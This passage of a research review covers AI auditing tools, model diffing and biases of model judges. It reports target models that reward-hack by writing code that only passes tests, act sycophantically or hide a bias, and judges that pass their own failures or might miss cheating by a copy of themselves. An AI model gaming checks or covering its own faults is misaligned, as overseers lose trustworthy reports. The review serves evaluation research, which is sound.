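Part of the reason is that the investigator made little use of the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often had the target begin with words the target would probably have used anyway.

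Other tools distracted the investigator. When it could read the results of Petri audits, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found the target that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri, but its success at finding the one that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Those audits used an early version of Petri with its default instructions, which focus on high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so the current version might do better. Steering the targets toward honesty often made them confess to misconduct they don't engage in.

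The investigator also misread good evidence. One target becomes much peppier over a conversation. The Petri summaries described this rising enthusiasm, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. Another target cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passes the given tests. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Giving an investigator more access to the target won't correct mistakes like these.

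A tool helped most when its output suggested an obvious next test. One target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the investigator rarely discovered this without extra tools. In user simulation, the target writes the user messages, and this target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different labs, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. Internal features similarly helped the investigator find a different target's hidden bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them, though this target was one of the 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools.

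### How the investigator's context changes the result

An investigator designs the situations where it observes the target, so anything that changes its designs can change its findings. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this by running Petri with different background material for the investigator. They audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as coding agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5 as the investigator. Some investigators received no extra material, some could browse a real codebase for inspiration, and others could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. They ran about 20 audits for each combination, and three judges scored each audit from 1 to 10.

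The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks pass without doing the work. The table gives the average scores.

| Investigator | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
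| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the transcripts and abstract multiplied the odds of a higher score by 24.7 (95 percent interval 12.4 to 49.2), while the codebase multiplied them by 0.28 (0.15 to 0.52). If half of the audits would otherwise score above a given level, these figures imply that about 96 percent would with the transcripts and abstract, and about 22 percent would with the codebase. Scores also depended on the investigator. Without extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 as a target when GPT-5.6 Sol investigated it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did.

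In a follow-up, the abstract without the transcripts produced most of the increase in scores, even though the transcripts show what has made this target cheat before. The abstract describes coding tasks made impossible by a conflict between the instructions and the tests, so it probably gave the investigators an effective scenario to copy. When the researchers used another study's instructions for investigating reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, although a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs.

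The codebase may have restricted the investigator's choice of scenarios, or made the scenarios realistic enough that the target behaved better. In the two pairs where reward hacking clearly fell, the judges rated scenarios as more realistic with the codebase. This is weak evidence, because the judges barely agreed with one another on realism.

The extra material had no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, but it could change how two models compared. When GPT-5.6 Sol investigated without extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok scored 3.4. When it had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok scored 5.0, so the clear difference between them disappeared and may have reversed.

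Disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain shifts as large as those in reward hacking. The three judges agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on reward hacking, 0.75 on sycophancy and 0.63 on harmful compliance. Slater and colleagues did not compare the judges with human raters.

The reward-hacking scores could all be correct, because the investigators put the targets in different situations. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several investigators before relying on one. Scores from audits with different investigators or background material are not safe to compare.

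### Describing how two models differ

Giving two models the same prompts avoids that problem because both face the same conditions. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two responses. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarized each group in a statement such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers discarded groups in which fewer than 65 percent of the differences went in the same direction.

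To test a statement, they gave a judge both models' responses to 500 new prompts. The judge didn't know which model the statement was about. For each prompt, it picked the response that fitted the statement better, or picked neither. A statement's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked a response. Its accuracy is the share of those picks that came from the model named in the statement, so guessing would give 50 percent.

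Earlier work had combined the two measures into a single score, equivalent to

f × (2a − 1)

where f is frequency and a is accuracy. A behavior that appears on 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55 percent of the time. The former could be a rare and dangerous habit, while the latter is barely a difference at all, so it makes sense to report the measures separately.

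Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They ran all the responses through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features that were active more often for one model's responses than for the other's. The autoencoder method needed only text from the two models being compared, because the internal activity came from Llama.

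They tried both methods on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original. The table shows some statements from the method that used only a language model. Three other models rated each statement from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was.

| Model described | Statement | Accuracy (%) | Frequency (%) | Interest |
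|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2 | 82.6 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Often invents facts | 71.3 | 39.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0 | 87.4 | 1.0 |

The two methods were about equally good at generalizing to new prompts. On the fine-tuned models, both averaged above 87 percent accuracy. On the Gemini releases, which differ less, the language-model method averaged 63.4 percent and the feature-based method 72.3 percent. Interest ratings were similar and fairly low, averaging 1.8 to 2.7. The methods differed mainly in abstraction, which the same three models rated from 1 (particular words or symbols) to 5 (broad patterns of behavior). The language-model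 method averaged about 4 and the feature-based method 2.4 to 3.5. For example, the language-model method identified that Gemini used more tables, while the feature-based method identified that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table.

The more abstract statements are usually more useful for describing dispositions. The interest ratings are harder to trust because they depend heavily on wording. The statement about harmful advice scored 2.7, but the feature-based method's version, which added that the advice goes against common practice and sounds overconfident, scored 4.3.

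Gemini 2.5 Flash both helped write the statements and judged them, so the test could miss an error it made consistently. The researchers therefore checked some statements by counting. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original, and the share of Gemini responses containing a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

Neither method detected that the fine-tuned Gemma model tends to assume the user is a woman. The model did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit this assumption. Even on the 57 most suitable prompts, the original and fine-tuned models each made it less than 7 percent of the time. Accuracy and frequency don't measure omissions like this one, because they can only show whether the statements in a description are true.

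### Tests for a written profile

A profile of a single model needs similar tests. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Report Cards* that a written summary of a model should be specific, faithful and readable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their summaries by reading a few of a model's answers at a time and updating its draft after each batch.

They tested whether the summaries were specific by giving another model summaries of two models and each model's answers to a three-question quiz, and asking it to match them. On exam topics, it was right 62 to 75 percent of the time. A simple rule that assigned the better quiz result to the model with the higher overall score was right 61 to 72 percent of the time, so the summaries added at most three points. The summaries added more on two sets of questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would agree to changes in its values, where accuracy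 was 74 and 80 percent with the summaries and 56 and 60 percent with the rule.

A few sample answers did even better than the summaries on these questions, at 90 and 95 percent. Much of that advantage came from style. When the researchers removed the models' explanations and kept only their final choices, the summaries did best.

A summary is faithful if it gives the right impression of how good the model is. The researchers tested this by having a judge choose the better model from pairs of summaries, then comparing the resulting ratings with ratings based on the models' answers. The summaries matched the answer-based ratings more closely than general popularity ratings or a few sample answers did. But the test covered only exam topics and Chinese grammar, so it doesn't show that the summaries describe dispositions faithfully.

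Eighteen volunteers gave 230 sets of ratings for readability, with averages above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. They saw an excerpt from the summary next to a single question and answer, so they could judge whether it was clear but not whether it was true of the model in general. Ratings from language models given the same instructions agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers' ratings.

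Profiles can look detailed without passing any such test. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) profiled 18 models using 21 prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the responses and then wrote a narrative report on each model. The sycophancy score came from two prompts, one based on the premise that the Earth is flat and the other on the premise that the Eiffel Tower was a military watchtower. Each was worth up to two points, so Grok 4's score of 0.25 means one point out of four. Pei and colleagues conclude that sycophancy varies dramatically because developers use different alignment strategies. Two prompts are very little evidence for that, especially as the study didn't vary how any model was trained.

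The profiles also include a Myers-Briggs personality type, and 16 of the 18 models came out as either ISTJ or ESTJ. The prompts may explain much of this. A model gets an S for listing facts when asked to summarize the key events of a Moon mission, and a J for writing a structured itinerary when asked for a three-day travel plan, so it would get both letters just by doing what the user asked.

The method includes none of the steps needed to validate these profiles: sampling each prompt repeatedly, comparing the scores with those of human raters and a second judge, and checking whether the profiles predict behavior on new prompts. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge, was also one of the 18 models, and it gave itself a perfect score for resisting sycophancy. It may well have deserved that score, since it is easy to reject the claim that the Earth is flat, but we can't tell with only one judge.

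## Whether judges favor their own output

Claude Opus 4.1's perfect score for itself illustrates a common difficulty with model judges. They often rate their own answers above other models' answers, but their own answers may be better. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output more than its quality justifies, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality.

### Early explanations

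Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave to its own. They had no human ratings of the summaries, but they found a sign of bias by comparing the models' preferences. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agree about a pair of summaries, one by each, the probabilities they give to their own should add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair gave its own summaries too high a probability, though the sum doesn't show which.

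Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favored their own summaries because they recognized them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, which raised accuracy above 90 percent, and found that versions that recognized their writing better also preferred it more strongly. This correlation suggests that recognition causes the preference but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish it. The preferences were also unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent and Llama 2 89 percent.

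Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with people. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. Their measure is

P(judge picks its own reply | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people picked the other)

A score of zero means that the judge agrees with people equally often whether its own reply won or lost. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its reply but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other reply, for a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight. In one case, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

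The measure treats people's votes as correct. GPT-4 won about 88 percent of the votes, so its few losses probably include many close calls and careless votes. Any judge would agree with people less often on those, so some of the 0.52 may not be self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that a judge might favor its own text because the text is predictable, without recognizing it as its own. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity. Most of the models they could test favored low-perplexity replies more than people did, and this preference was about as strong whether or not the model had written the replies. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge in their study, so the explanation remains untested on that model.

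### Comparison with a gold judgment

A gold judgment is a verdict that researchers treat as correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took theirs from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give the same answers. In their model of the judge, this difference equals the average over prompts of

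σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias toward its own, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference into a probability. If the answers are equally good and b is 0.4, the judge picks its own about 60 percent of the time instead of 50, for a score of 10 points.

Using gold judges as the baseline can reverse an apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, giving them a win rate of 52.3 percent when the gold judges gave them 54.5 percent. Comparing only the two models' ratings would have suggested that Qwen favored itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0 percent.

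The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. On 100 prompts, the gold judgment and human annotators gave one model similar win rates (66 and 63 percent) but agreed on only 74 of the individual comparisons.

It also assumes that an unbiased judge would assess quality correctly, which is doubtful for weak models. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50 percent win rate, so if its answers deserve to win 8 percent of the time, it will score 42 points without favoring its own output. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but their results may mostly show that larger models are better at judging.

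### Favoring an answer that is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers remove the need for gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers to math problems, exam questions and programming tasks with the answers of seven other models. They considered cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two figures:

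legitimate share = cases where the judge picks its own correct answer / cases where it picks its own answer

harmful self-preference = cases where the judge picks its own wrong answer / cases where its own answer is wrong

Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97 percent on math. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86 percent of the time on math and 73 percent on exam questions. Both results are possible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Its own answer is right in 90 pairs, and it picks its own in 88 of those and in 8 of the other 10. Its legitimate share is 88 of 96, or 92 percent, and its harmful self-preference is 8 of 10, or 80 percent.

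Models that were more accurate at the tasks were also more accurate judges, but they tended to have higher harmful self-preference. A strong judge would therefore make fewer errors of this kind overall, but would be less trustworthy on questions it had answered incorrectly itself.

Harmful self-preference may not measure favoritism, because a judge can pick its own wrong answer for other reasons. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation may well repeat it when checking the result, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any other model.

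### An equally wrong answer from another model

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is the average of

v(judge's own wrong answer) − v(another model's wrong answer)

where v is the probability that the judge votes for the answer when comparing it with a better one. The better answer is the same in both comparisons. If the judge is simply bad at the question, the two probabilities should be about equal. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they used answers that gold judges had ranked below the reference answer.

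They repeated four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both of the 2025 studies above, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the judge's general difficulty with the question accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant after accounting for this difficulty, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance if no judge favored itself. This is strong evidence that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference, but also that some of it is real.

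The average hides large differences between models, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Average vote for its own losing answer (%) | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5 | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8 | −0.2 |
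| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B gave about half its vote to any losing answer, as a judge picking at random would. The two largest models kept about a third of their apparent self-preference on exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B showed none on math, so a judge's bias on one task may not predict its bias on another.

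GPT-4's result on summaries seems to contradict the original finding by Panickssery and colleagues, but the choice of comparison models may partly explain it. These models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4. The method ensures only that both summaries lost to the same reference, so a newer model's losing summary could still be better than GPT-4's. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that, across all their judges, the comparison models had similar overall win rates to the judge (a correlation of 0.85). They also reached similar conclusions when they used only comparison models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

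A judge's errors are a problem for anyone relying on its scores, whether they come from favoritism or a lack of skill. Whatever the reason, Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own wrong exam answers more often than not. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer won't help a judge that can't tell whether the answer is correct.

### Grading against a rubric

Newer judges also show some self-preference when they grade one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 models lists of requirements and had them mark each as met or not met. On two benchmarks, a program could check every requirement. One tested simple instructions such as "no commas", and the other tested code. For each judge, the researchers calculated

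share of its own failures that it marks as passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. "Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family, because a judge may favor those too. The ratio accounts for a judge's general leniency, but it assumes the judge's failures are no harder to spot than other models'.

On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20.2, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. Qwen3-235B and two of the three Gemma models showed no clear self-preference. On simple instructions, all the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

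GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the code requirements correctly, so its ratio multiplies a small error rate and is less alarming than it sounds. If a judge wrongly passes 0.5 percent of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 means that it wrongly passes 10 percent of its own.

GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the others, so its failures may be subtler. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups but 0 in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was close to 1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect for GPT-5 and possibly more for GPT-OSS-120B.

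The third benchmark covered medical conversations. Some of its requirements are matters of judgment, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Differences of this size could easily change a ranking. But the two Llama 4 models were less likely to overlook their own failures than those of other models. In a comparison similar to Roytburg and colleagues', on requirements that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass itself as to pass Claude.

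### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The measure is

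P(judge picks its own answer both times) − P(judge picks a given third-party answer both times)

The second term, which comes from pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer, corrects for how consistently the judge chooses in general. The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models clearly favored their own answers, nine clearly favored other models', and three were close to neutral. Models that wrote better or judged more accurately were not reliably less biased.

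These results suggest that judges are biased against their own output about as often as they are biased in favor of it. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that subtracting the second, third-party term removes general preferences for length or style, but it does so only partly. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will pick its own unusually often, and the third-party term won't reflect this because it averages over answers of every length. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it favors a style it doesn't use itself.

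The answers counted as equal may also differ more in quality than the threshold suggests. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for counting two answers as equal. Three human experts' groupings of similar answers matched the automatic classification in 79.8 percent of cases, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. Other evidence also suggests that self-preference depends on the setting. For example, it disappeared in a blind experiment.

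### Why a judge might favor itself

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026), models answered questions about long passages, explained their answers, and then judged their own work against other models'. The researchers separately asked each judge which answer it had written. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, the correlation between claiming to have written an answer and preferring it was 0.63.

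The link is fairly strong, but the cause could run in either direction. A judge could prefer its wrong answer because it believes the answer is correct, and claim to have written it for the same reason, as the models in Davidson and colleagues' tests seemed to do.

Mahbub and Feng tried to settle this by making authorship harder to recognize. They had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then identified their own answers as theirs less often, and when their answer was wrong and the other was right, they were more likely to choose the right one. Accuracy in these cases rose from 28.8 to 32.2 percent for Kimi K2 and from 26.8 to 33.5 percent for Mistral Small. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers, and the edits affected judges less when they were comparing two other models' answers. This is good evidence that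 wording contributes to self-preference, but the effect was small, and judges still chose their own wrong answers most of the time.

Removing more of the difference in style had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in its own words, it became better at identifying its own answers and favored its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judge then relied on which answer it agreed with. The effect of agreement is hard to remove because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

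Another test swapped the explanations, pairing the correct answer with one written by the judge and the wrong answer with one written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, even though they had originally chosen the wrong one, so familiar writing could outweigh their agreement with an answer. Weaker judges were more likely to stick with their original answer when it came with the other model's explanation.

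Pombal and colleagues tested recognition and predictability as explanations for self-preference in nine open-weight models. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. Among the most predictable answers, whichever model wrote them, the ratio was still 1.48 on code but only 1.03 on medical conversations. Predictability may therefore explain most of the bias on medical conversations, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain the bias on code.

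### What the remedies cost

Several remedies reduce self-preference without a large loss of accuracy, but none removes it reliably.

| Remedy | Effect on self-preference | Effect on accuracy or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace two words in the judge's answer (Mahbub and Feng) | In four additional judges, accuracy in harmful cases rose by 3 to 7 points | Overall accuracy changed by −2.8 to +5.4 points and rose for six of nine judges |
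| Choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority (Yang, Hu and colleagues) | Fell by 31.5 percent on average in four strongly biased judges | Judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers, but each comparison needed more computation |
| Take the majority verdict of five judges (Pombal and colleagues) | For GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 | Accuracy on simple instructions stayed the same or rose, but each answer needed five judges |

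Averages can be misleading here too, because the effects differ between judges. DeepSeek-V3 lost the 2.8 points after word replacement, although it was one of the judges most prone to favoring its own wrong answers. The gain from judging five qualities separately came largely from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent.

A panel of judges can't correct errors that its members share. On the code requirements that all 12 models had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, so the judges tended to mark the same failures as passes. Judges showed little self-preference on simple instructions, and using a panel had no clear effect on it.

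Another option is to rewrite all the answers in the same style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers, which reduced the score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting model needs to be a third party, since the problem got worse when Mahbub and Feng had the judge do the paraphrasing. A more invasive method edits a judge's internal activity to suppress self-preference, but according to Mahbub and Feng, it reversed roughly half of the cases where a judge had correctly preferred its own answer.

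The evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers if they reasoned first, especially if they had been trained to reason at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers, reasoning often made no difference or increased the gap. For Qwen2.5-14B on math, the excess of votes for its own wrong answers rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Pombal and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how both findings could be true. With more reasoning, it made fewer mistakes on simple instructions (its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent), but a larger share of the remaining mistakes were in its own favor (its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63).

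### From answer quality to dispositions

Nearly all of this research concerns how judges rate the quality of answers. When a judge rates dispositions, the corresponding error would be to score its own habits too leniently, for example by overlooking flattery in its own transcripts that it would mark in another model's. A judge could make either error without the other, so although Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers to its own, it might still overlook its own flattery.

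There is little direct evidence of this second error. The closest is *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it is attributed to them than when it is described neutrally. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced. This matters for agents that check their own work, but a lenient rating of one action doesn't show how much a judge would misstate the frequency of a behavior across many transcripts.

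Some of the medical rubrics in Pombal and colleagues' study describe conduct. Self-preference was stronger on requirements about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on items that describe a fault, where a judge favors itself by failing to report the fault. This suggests that a judge's ratings of its own traits might be at least as biased as its ratings of its own answers. But the study used the majority verdict of model judges as its reference, so it can't show how the ratings compare with human ones.

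A direct test could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' method. People would first rate how flattering the transcripts from several models are, including the judge's. The judge would then score its own transcripts and other models' transcripts that people had rated equally flattering. Lower flattery scores for its own transcripts would indicate favoritism. Without this matching, a judge that is lenient about flattery in every model could appear to favor itself just because it flatters more than the others and so benefits most from the leniency.

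Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible not to let a model score its own behavior. Contreras followed this rule by excluding judges made by the target's developer. Mahbub and Feng recommend excluding the model under evaluation. They also warn that a model monitoring another copy of itself might miss cheating, though they didn't test this. Excluding only the target may not be enough, since judges may also favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this bias among judges that never score their own output.

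## Whether judges favor their own family and similar models

A tester who stops a model from scoring itself may still choose another model from the same family as the judge. Family preference is a judge's tendency to favor output from its own model family beyond what quality explains. As with self-preference, a judge may also rate such output highly because it is good.

### Four families judging one another

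*Who Judges Matters* tested four open-weight families released in 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The researchers collected answers from each family to 194 prompts from public chat benchmarks. A judge from each family then compared the answers from all six pairs of families on every prompt, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons that the family wins, with ties counting as half. A comparison also counts as a tie if the judge picks different winners in the two orders.

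| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Difference within the judge's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |

The last column compares each judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others, which is the obvious way to look for bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of +0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. On this comparison, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks neutral.

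But the other three judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's, so the answers themselves probably differed in quality. Comparing different judges' support for the same family avoids this problem. Qwen's answers got 0.076 more from the Qwen judge than from the others, and Yi's answers got 0.076 more from the Yi judge, so the two judges favored their families equally. (Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.)

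### Where answer quality enters

The researchers split judge j's support for family c into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average score, a_j is how far the judge's scores are above or below that average in general, b_c is the general strength of the family's answers, and γ_jc is any extra score this judge gives this family. Family preference is γ_ff, the extra score when judge and answers both come from family f. Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so every judge's average score is 0.5. Therefore μ is 0.5 and a_j is 0 for every judge. The b terms sum to zero, as do the γ terms for any one judge or any one family.

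With four families, the two comparisons then work out as

within one judge's verdicts: 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

between judges: 4/3 × γ_ff

The strength term b_f cancels in the comparison between judges, because they all assess the same family, but it remains in the comparison within one judge's verdicts. For Qwen, b is about +0.063 and γ about +0.057, so this second comparison gives 4/3 × 0.120 = 0.160. For Yi, b is about −0.060 and γ is again +0.057, so the two nearly cancel and hide a preference as large as Qwen's.

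The four differences between judges are not fully independent. When the Qwen judge favors Qwen over Yi, it also lowers Yi's support from outside judges, which makes the Yi judge look more favorable to Yi by comparison. But a bias in one judge adds only a ninth of its size to each of the other families' figures, so a single biased judge could not have produced this table.

On average, a model family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a related judge than from unrelated ones (95 percent interval 5.3 to 8.4). This is larger than most gaps between neighboring models at the top of AlpacaEval, a public ranking based on model judges, where the median gap was 1.1 points. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests family preference could change a close ranking.

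The direction of the result is more certain than its size. All 72 alternative analyses gave positive figures, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut the main figure to 3.7. Repeating the test with each family's smaller model as judge gave 6.6 points overall, though the effects for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

### Human labels and familiar text

The researchers also checked the result against human labels. Two people independently compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source, and they agreed on 266. The researchers matched 248 of these to the judges' verdicts and ran a regression. The coefficient for the judge and the answer coming from the same model family was 0.370 when the regression left out the human verdict and 0.382 when it was included.

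Every answer had one related judge and three unrelated ones, so better answers were no more likely to have a related judge. Controlling for quality was therefore very unlikely to change the result, and the design is a better reason than this check to rule out general quality. A Gemma judge could still be better than the others at seeing the merits of Gemma's answers, and the human labels can't settle that. The judges as a panel matched the human verdict on only 57 percent of the 266 pairs, compared with 42 percent for always giving the most common verdict.

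A plausible explanation is that judges favor text that is familiar to them. The researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to the opening of each answer. On average, judges assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability when a related model had written it. An answer's odds of winning were about 35 percent higher with a related judge before the researchers controlled for this probability, and about 12 percent higher afterward. The regression coefficient fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

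The regression doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference, because shared training could independently make a relative's text more predictable and more appealing. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the coefficients even if that variable explains none of the effect. A better test would vary how predictable the text is while keeping its quality the same. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favor predictable text whoever wrote it, which makes familiarity a more credible explanation for family preference.

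### When the order decides the verdict

In 55.4 percent of the comparisons, the judge's verdict reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The rate was 78.8 percent for Gemma, 53.4 for Yi, 47.3 for Llama and 42.1 for Qwen.

Random indecision can't explain the higher rates. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p each time. Its verdict reverses if it picks that answer once and the other answer once, which has probability

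2p(1 − p)

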